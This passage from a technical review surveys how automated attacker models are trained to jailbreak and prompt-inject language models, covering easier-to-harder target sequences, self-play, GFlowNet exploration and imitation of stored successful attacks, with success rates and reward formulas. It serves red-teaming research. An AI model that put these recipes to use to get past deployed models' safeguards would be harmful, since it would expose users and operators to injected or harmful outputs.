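| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

With one attempt instead of ten, the last attacker succeeded 69.6% of the time on Luna and 18.3% on Terra. These figures include the training cases. On the other 380 cases, its ASR@10 works out to about 93% on Luna and 39% on Terra, so the attacker hadn't just memorised what worked on GitHub tasks.

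The attacker's final success rate depended heavily on which model it trained against first. The attacker that started with GPT-4o-mini did well against that model, but Luna blocked nearly everything it wrote. Later training against Luna therefore had almost no successes to reinforce, and the attacker finished with an ASR@10 of 1.4%. Starting with GPT-5-nano instead raised this to 87.5%.

Yin and colleagues compared attacks on one test case. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini learned to contradict the user's request openly, which robust models are trained to resist. The one trained on GPT-5-nano presented the planted task as compatible with the request, and the attackers from later stages refined that approach. This case fits the results, though one case can't establish a general pattern. Training on an easy target determines which tactics the attacker carries forward, much as filtering for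 success does when a developer selects demonstrations. Both methods help only if the next target shares some of the same weaknesses.

### A test before each stage

Even with the targets arranged from weakest to strongest, the attacker must succeed occasionally against the next target before training on it begins. Yin and colleagues require the share of informative groups, $\Lambda_K$, to exceed some minimum at the start of each stage. They give no number for this minimum, and instead freeze the current attacker, try it on the next target using the training tasks, and check whether its ASR is above zero.

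A developer can build the whole sequence from this test. At each step, the procedure selects the most robust available target on which the frozen attacker has succeeded at least once, or the final target as soon as it qualifies. It then trains the attacker on that target and tests again. If no target qualifies, the procedure stops and reports failure.

The test explains the two results on Terra. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 attempts, ten on each training case. After further training on Luna, it had an ASR@1 of 1.9% and an ASR@10 of 6.1%, or about 34 successes on 11 cases and none on the other 169.

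The successes were therefore highly concentrated in a few cases. If all cases had been equally hard, an ASR@1 of 1.9% would have made about 17% of groups of ten informative. In fact, at most 6% would have been. After training, the attacker still broke 58.3% of the GitHub cases, so what it learned on a few cases must have carried over to many others, or at least produced enough early successes on them for training to continue.

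The test is weak because a single success in 1,800 attempts would pass it. The procedure picks the most robust target that qualifies, so it tends to choose stages with few successes to learn from. The stage that worked began with about 34 successes, and the results don't show whether five would have been enough. A cautious developer could require successes on several different cases, which would also make the next stage less dependent on one lucky attack.

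### Reusing a trained attacker

Training against a new target can start from an already trained attacker instead of one fine-tuned on collected jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues tested the attacker from the Terra stage on six models it had never trained against. Its ASR@10 ranged from 21.8% on Google's Gemini-3.6-flash to 95.4% on a model from DeepSeek, and was 47.3% on OpenAI's newer GPT-6-Luna. The untrained attacker scored 0% on five of the six models and 0.2% on the other.

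They then continued training against one of the six, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. The attacker's ASR@10 rose from 35.5% to 82.3%, without a new sequence of easier targets. Against the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, it reached 73.9% with no further training, compared with 22.0% for the attacker they had started from. Meta had reported that the newer version was better at resisting prompt injection.

GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family, was too expensive for the researchers to train against. The Terra attacker reached an ASR@10 of 7.3% on it. The Terra stage began from 6.1% on its training cases, so further training might also work against Sol, but nobody has shown that it does.

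Reuse is efficient because the early stages can be run once for many targets, but it may also pass on a narrow set of tactics. In the researchers' case, every attacker after the one for GPT-4o-mini used variations on one approach. If that approach dominates generally, each new target will face variations of whatever worked on GPT-5-nano, and a developer might find the same kind of fault everywhere while missing others. This is a guess, because the researchers measured success but not variety. Starting several lineages from different easy targets would reduce the risk.

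### Self-play

In a target sequence, the developer decides when to move to a harder model. Self-play trains the attacker and its opponents together, so the difficulty can rise as the attacker improves. The largest known example is GPT-Red, an internal OpenAI attacker that the company described in its July 2026 post *GPT‑Red*.

GPT-Red trained alongside a varied set of defender models. It earned reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and still completing their original tasks, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as success. GPT-Red could send an attack, observe the response and try again.

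OpenAI reports that the training used as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (training that follows a model's initial training on text). In a recreation of an earlier red-teaming competition, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. The company also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure measures resistance to a single attacker, whose attacks had been used to train the model.

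Self-play could avoid the zero-reward problem if the defenders start out weak enough for some early attacks to succeed. A varied collection of defenders should help too, since the attacker can still learn from the weaker ones if others improve too quickly. But the post doesn't say which model GPT-Red started from, whether it had a supervised start, which reinforcement learning algorithm it used, or how well it would have done with any one component removed. OpenAI had trained a series of weaker attackers over the previous six months, and GPT-Red may have inherited something from them. Its success therefore isn't evidence that self-play works without demonstrations.

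OpenAI also argues that stronger defenders force GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, and says that an early version discovered a new class of prompt injection, but it reports no measure of diversity. In Tava's much smaller experiments, an attacker trained against an adapting target ended up with almost as narrow a range of attacks as one trained against a frozen target. An attacker can respond to a stronger defender by switching from one narrow tactic to another. A large and varied group of defenders might prevent that, but confirming it would require measuring attack diversity throughout training.

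### What collected jailbreaks could still add

All these alternatives can produce an attacker that works, so a collected jailbreak set isn't always necessary to start reinforcement learning. The better reason to use one is that it contains tactics the other methods might never produce. An attacker fine-tuned on its own outputs starts with the tactics it already tended to use. Detailed instructions are limited to the tactics a larger model generates, and training on easier targets favours whichever tactics succeed first. People who try to get around a chatbot's restrictions use different tactics, and the WildTeaming project found thousands of distinct ones in their conversations.

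An earlier post, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, explains that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. Collected jailbreaks could make the repetition worse, since they are known strategies. But they could also give an attacker more varied starting points, if reinforcement learning then has enough freedom to improve on them.

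A developer can use collected jailbreaks without fine-tuning the attacker on their wording. The NVIDIA instructions draw on about 20 suggested disguises per goal, and descriptions of tactics from user conversations could replace or extend that list. This would give the attacker more tactics to try. After training, the developer could also check the attacker's range by sampling a few thousand of its attacks and counting how many of the known jailbreak families appear. If many are missing, the attacker probably isn't testing the target as broadly as its success rate suggests.

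None of the studies described here tests all these options under the same conditions. They differ in base model, target, judge and kind of attack, since the target sequences and GPT-Red concern prompt injection while SEMA concerns jailbreaks. Feng, Liu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by running the released Jailbreak-R1 attacker alongside their own, SEMA, on HarmBench. SEMA's ASR@1 averaged 75.0% over three targets, against 22.4% for Jailbreak-R1. But SEMA could send up to seven messages per attempt and Jailbreak-R1 only one, and in SEMA's own tests, allowing more messages, up to seven, made its attacks more successful. With 50 attempts per goal against GPT-4.1-mini, Jailbreak-R1 reached 93.5% and SEMA nearly 100%. The gap on the first attempt is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker does better with or without collected jailbreaks.

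## Imitating the attacker's own discoveries after exploration

Reinforcement learning produces a record of every attack the attacker tried, including successful ones it later stopped writing. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, first posted in May 2024) proposed using the successful attacks as demonstrations. The training program stores them as the attacker explores. The developer then returns to the attacker as it was before exploration and fine-tunes it on the stored attacks.

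In 2022, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned an attacker on its own successes before reinforcement learning. They collected those successes by sampling a model that had not yet been trained to attack. Lee and colleagues moved this imitation step to the end of training, so the demonstrations came from an attacker already trained to search for attacks.

Their attacker writes a short request from scratch, with no assigned goal. The attack succeeds if the judge considers the target's answer harmful. Going by the published examples, most of the attacks are undisguised harmful requests.

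### Sampling in proportion to reward

The exploration stage trains the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward instead of maximising expected reward. An attack with half the reward of the best one should therefore appear half as often.

Let $y$ be an attack, $z$ the target's answer and $q(y,z)$ the judge's probability that the answer is harmful. The reward is

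$$R(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log q(y,z)\big]\right)\cdot \pi_{ref}(y)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor measures success. In practice, Lee and colleagues average over five answers, so this factor is the geometric mean of five probabilities, raised to the power $1/\beta$. They set β to 0.1, so the power is 10. If the judge gives all five answers 0.9, the factor is 0.35. If one of the five drops to 0.01, the factor falls to about 0.00004, so the reward strongly favours attacks that work every time.

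The second factor in the reward measures naturalness using $\pi_{ref}$, a frozen copy of the starting attacker. With γ set to 1, the GFlowNet is trained to sample attacks in proportion to the starting attacker's probability multiplied by the success factor, which has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. An attack that the starting attacker would write 1,000 times less often than another therefore needs about twice the probability from the judge to become equally common.

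Training uses the trajectory-balance loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \big(\log Z_\theta + \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log R(y)\big)^2$$

Here $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the log-probability that the current attacker writes $y$, summed over its tokens (the "trajectory"), and $R(y)$ is the reward for $y$. The single learned number $Z_\theta$ estimates the total reward of all possible attacks, a sum with far too many terms to compute. If the loss is zero for every attack, then $\pi_\theta(y) = R(y)/Z_\theta$, so the probability of each attack is proportional to its reward, as desired.

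This loss can be calculated for any attack, whoever wrote it. About half the attacks in each training batch come from a replay buffer, which stores earlier attacks. The attacker writes the rest, sometimes with extra randomness in its choice of words. A rare success can therefore keep influencing training long after the attacker has stopped producing it. GRPO, by contrast, normally learns only from fresh samples.

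The two factors are hard to balance. Lee and colleagues compare two grammatical attacks that both drew answers the judge rated almost certainly harmful. The longer attack's total reward was more than $10^{26}$ times smaller because the starting attacker gave it much less probability. Lowering β would give success more weight, but it could also push the attacker towards odd text that fools the judge. Lowering γ would favour fluent but harmless requests.

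### Why the attacker starts again

For the imitation stage, Lee and colleagues keep attacks whose success score exceeds 0.7 (before it is raised to the power 10) and whose log-probability under the starting attacker exceeds −100. They then restore the attacker's initial weights and train it to maximise the likelihood of these attacks.

The reset undoes any narrowing that happened during exploration but keeps the attacks found along the way. Maximum likelihood training then pushes the attacker to cover the whole stored set, including successes from early in the search. It also gives every stored attack the same weight. For example, if two equally natural families of attack get judge probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75, both pass the threshold and their examples count equally in the imitation stage, whereas the GFlowNet reward makes the first family about 11 times as common as the second.

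This weights each attack equally, so families with more stored attacks get more weight. If exploration stored 8,000 attacks from the first family and 800 from the second, the imitation stage would use the same ten-to-one ratio. A developer could correct this by clustering the stored attacks and sampling evenly from the clusters, much as Guo and colleagues did with collected jailbreaks.

The imitation stage also can't add a family that exploration never found. The reset returns such a family to its original probability, and fine-tuning on other attacks then usually lowers it. Exploration ran for 5,000 updates on 128 attacks each. Roughly 320,000 of those attacks were new, so a family with a one-in-a-million probability per attack would probably never appear.

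Imitation is impossible if exploration finds no attacks to imitate. Lee and colleagues replaced the GFlowNet with an existing method that combines PPO with a reward for novelty. Against Llama 2-7B-Chat, the PPO method produced no attacks above the thresholds, while the GFlowNet produced 9,021.

### Results with and without the imitation stage

Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2B, a small Google chat model, and tested them on that model and ten others. The table shows the share of 1,024 attacks that succeeded on three of these models, averaged over five runs.

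| Attacker | Gemma-2B (training target) | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Five examples in the instructions | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% |
| GFlowNet only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| GFlowNet, then reset and imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% |
| Reward maximisation (REINFORCE) | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

The imitation stage raised success on the training target from 11.6% to 85.2%. Without it, the GFlowNet attacker did worse than an attacker that was given five harmful requests in its instructions. Against this target, the attacks collected during exploration were evidently more useful than the attacker it produced. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, had the highest success rate on Gemma-2B, but it generated nearly the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed on almost every other model.

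Lee and colleagues trained GFlowNets with values of β from 0.01 to 1. The GFlowNet alone produced attacks that were either successful but repetitive or varied but ineffective. After the imitation stage, the attacker's prompts were both successful and varied over most of that range. Against Llama 2, for example, 62.7% of its attacks succeeded, and their mean embedding distance was 0.68. The PPO attacker with a novelty reward reached a distance of 0.85 on the same target, but none of its attacks succeeded.

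The final attacker might simply recite the stored attacks, since its 1,000 fine-tuning updates of 2,048 examples each made about 227 passes through the 9,021 attacks collected against Llama 2. But those attacks had all scored above 0.7, so an attacker that copied them exactly would probably succeed more often than the final attacker's 62.7%. This suggests that the final attacker writes many attacks of its own, though some stored attacks may have scored above 0.7 by luck. Counting the exact copies in its output would settle the question.

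The imitation stage is quick because it needs no new answers from the target or verdicts from the judge. Against Llama 2, exploration took 41 hours and 37 minutes, while imitation took just under two hours, or 4.5% of the total. A developer can also reuse the stored attacks for a new target by scoring them again, keeping those that pass and repeating only the imitation stage. Lee and colleagues found that this worked better than using the old attacker unchanged.

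The imitation stage also copies the judge's mistakes. When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier as the judge, it gave high scores to attacks that Llama 2 had refused. One refusal scored 0.90 with this classifier and 0.01 with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Such attacks would pass the thresholds for the stored set, and fine-tuning would treat them as successes.

### The supervised start behind the method

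Although the method puts imitation after exploration, the "initial" attacker had already been through a supervised stage. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, on 3,003 harmful requests from two public datasets. They used 200 updates of 1,024 examples each, or about 68 passes through the data, while Jailbreak-R1 used two passes.

The full order is therefore imitation, exploration, reset and imitation again. The initial supervised stage determines what the attacker tries first during exploration and which attacks count as natural. The reset also returns the attacker to the fine-tuned model from that stage rather than the original GPT-2.

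The starting attacker rarely succeeded (first row of the table). The GFlowNet could still learn from its failures because the reward uses the judge's probability, which varies even among unsuccessful attacks. But Lee and colleagues didn't test a GFlowNet that started from plain GPT-2, so their results don't show that exploration can begin without collected examples.

### Changing the target between searches

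Yun, St-Charles and colleagues reported in *Active Attacks* (September 2025) that this method can still get stuck on one subject. In one set of examples, every attack asked how to find out where someone lives. The attacks were still fairly far apart by embedding distance, so this measure missed the problem. Yun and colleagues therefore sorted attacks into 11 categories of harm, plus one for harmless requests, and measured the share of attack pairs that fell into different categories.

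Active Attacks pauses the GFlowNet's exploration every 1,000 updates. The developer then fine-tunes the target to refuse the attacks collected so far, resets the attacker to its starting weights and empties the replay buffer. A separate archive keeps the successful attacks from every round. After 5,000 updates, the developer fine-tunes the attacker on the whole archive.

Changing the target and resetting the attacker solve different problems. If only the target changed, the attacker would start the next round specialized in attacks that no longer work, and could face the zero-reward problem. If only the attacker were reset, it would probably find the same easy attacks again. With both changes, the attacker restarts from its broader initial mix of attacks against a target that refuses the easy ones. The main comparison includes both changes, so it can't show how much each contributes.

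To compare the methods, Yun and colleagues trained copies of a target to refuse one method's attacks and then tried the other method's attacks on them. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 31.28% of the attacks from Active Attacks got past the copy trained on attacks from Lee and colleagues' full method, while only 0.07% of the attacks from Lee and colleagues' method got past the copy trained on Active Attacks. The second figure is only about two attacks out of some 3,000, so the relative gain of more than 400 times that Yun and colleagues report means little. The absolute gap is more convincing. Across four targets, 24% to 31% of the attacks from Active Attacks succeeded, compared with at most 0.65% of those from Lee and colleagues' method, although results varied widely between runs.

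The wider search lowered the success rate somewhat. Against the original targets, attacks from Active Attacks succeeded 88.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.6% for the earlier method. Repeatedly training the target added only 78 minutes of computing time to the 22.5 hours of exploration.

These results and Tava's, in which an adapting target did not prevent narrowing, could both hold. Tava's attacker kept its weights from one round to the next, and Tava measured the variety of the attacker's current attacks. Yun and colleagues reset the attacker and train the final version on attacks from every round. That archive could be broad even if each round is narrow, as long as different rounds converge on different kinds of attack.

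Pushing the attacker towards new regions can also lead it to the judge's errors. One of the published successes is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the judge flagged as specialised medical advice. As the target learns to refuse real attacks, harmless questions that the judge wrongly flags could become an easier source of reward. They would also make the archive look more varied by filling additional categories. People could check a sample from each round to estimate how often this happens.

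Each round also begins by resetting the attacker to the same supervised model, a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 updates on harmful requests from the same two datasets. A kind of attack that this model is very unlikely to produce is therefore unlikely at the start of every round, although the changed target strengthens the incentive to find it.

### Instability and the pull of the starting attacker

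In *Stable-GFlowNet* (May 2026), Kwon, Baek and colleagues traced much of the remaining collapse to $Z_\theta$, the estimate of total reward. If the estimate is too low, the loss compensates by making the attacks in a batch more likely, even if they are mediocre, and if it is too high, the loss makes good attacks less likely. These errors would cancel out over infinitely many fresh samples from the attacker, but each of Kwon and colleagues' batches contained only 12 attacks, four of them from a replay buffer.

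Their solution compares attacks in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(y_1,y_2) = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)} - \log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2$$

If one attack earns twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, whatever the total reward $Z$ is. Comparing pairs of attacks therefore cancels $Z$ without changing the ideal attacker. Let $f(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y) - \log R(y)$. The average loss over independent pairs from the attacker is twice the variance of $f$, so it is zero only when $f$ is constant. The probabilities are then proportional to the rewards, and since they add up to 1, they equal $R(y)/Z$.

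Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the target's randomness could easily explain such small differences. They replace the naturalness factor in the reward with a filter that penalises an attack if the average log-probability of its seven least likely tokens is too low. This catches gibberish, but among attacks that pass, it doesn't favour those the reference model was already likely to write.

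In the main comparison, each attacker wrote 1,024 attacks against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Kwon and colleagues grouped the successful attacks by embedding similarity and counted the groups. Stable-GFlowNet averaged 134 groups over three runs, while the earlier GFlowNet averaged about 18. Their success rates were nearly equal, at 92.6% and 93.8%. The earlier GFlowNet's problem here was repetition, whereas in Lee and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2B it was a low success rate.

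The description of the earlier GFlowNet includes the trajectory-balance loss and a replay buffer but no imitation stage. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Stable-GFlowNet would beat Lee and colleagues' full method, whose final stage was meant to restore variety. Stable-GFlowNet has no reset or final imitation stage. It starts from a fine-tuned attacker and is designed to prevent the collapse during exploration.

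Counting groups also favours attackers that succeed often. The released Jailbreak-R1 attacker succeeded in 7.4% of its attempts, or about 75 times, but nearly every success formed its own group, so more attempts might well have added more groups. Its attacks were also further apart on average than Stable-GFlowNet's (0.80 against 0.48), although Kwon and colleagues had not trained it against this target.

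A separate test compared ways of keeping the attacks readable. The table shows how many groups were found with each loss, without the rule that ignores nearly equal pairs.

| How the reward discourages gibberish | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplies by the reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Requires a minimum total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
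| Filters on the seven least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Removing the reference probability from the reward and using the token filter instead increased the number of groups about fivefold with either loss. Switching to the pairwise loss had a smaller effect, increasing the number by 43% with the reference probability and by 61% with the filter. Replacing $Z_\theta$ with the batch mean or median worked about as well as the pairwise loss, with 106 and 110 groups. Ignoring nearly equal pairs, which is possible only with the pairwise loss, raised the total to 121. The figures include no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

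Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned their attacker on harmful requests from the same two datasets as Lee and colleagues. If they used this fine-tuned attacker as the reference, as in the earlier method, multiplying by its probability made the final attacker favour whatever the fine-tuning had made likely. The developer needs some guard against gibberish, since training with either loss found nothing without one. But a guard that only rejects unreadable text leaves the attacker much freer to move away from its demonstrations.

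### Imitation before, during and after exploration

Imitation can also guide reinforcement learning while it is running. *Imitation Guided Automated Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal known as iART, combined the two to find attacks that were both harmful and varied without exhaustive searching. It reports doing so efficiently on several models. One general way to guide exploration like this is to add the likelihood of the demonstrations to the reward:

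$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}[\log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

A larger λ keeps the attacker closer to the demonstrations $D$. After an ordinary supervised start, reinforcement learning can gradually erase what the attacker learned by imitation, but here the demonstrations influence training for as long as λ stays above zero. This could preserve a rare tactic that exploration would otherwise drop, or a useless one, so the demonstrations must still be worth imitating late in training.

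*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, August 2026) used the same order of stages as Lee and colleagues but treated the first supervised stage as an explicit part of the method, intended to weaken the attacker's own safety training and teach it the form of an attack. The attacker, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, then went through GFlowNet training and finally learned to imitate its own successful attacks. After the first stage alone, 8% of its attacks succeeded and their average similarity was 0.62. After all three stages, 79% succeeded and the average similarity was 0.54.

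The attacker became more varied as it became more successful, unlike most attackers trained to maximise reward. Ozcam and colleagues don't report results between the GFlowNet stage and the final imitation stage, so it isn't clear which stage increased the variety. They also report no repeated runs.

They did test the starting data separately. They removed near-duplicates from Lee and colleagues' collection, which left 2,500 requests, and added 600 examples of manipulation they wrote themselves. They kept the later stages the same and report that the new set improved results in both English and Turkish, so the choice of demonstrations still seemed to matter after exploration and a second round of imitation. Since they removed duplicates and added new tactics at the same time, the improvement could have come from either change.

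How good the demonstrations must be depends on when they are used. Before exploration, they only need to get the attacker writing relevant requests, even if most of those requests fail. Lee and colleagues' starting attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time, and Yun and colleagues' less than 2% on average. Demonstrations that guide the attacker throughout exploration have to be better, because their influence lasts. Imitation after exploration uses attacks that the search has found to work against the actual target, so no working attacks need to be collected beforehand. However, the search must find varied successes, and the judge must detect them.

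In principle, a developer could use the last approach without any collected attacks, by starting the attacker from its own unfiltered outputs, as in SEMA, and later training it to imitate the successes it discovers. The GFlowNet studies don't test this, because Lee, Yun, Kwon, Ozcam and their colleagues all began with a few thousand harmful requests that other people had assembled.
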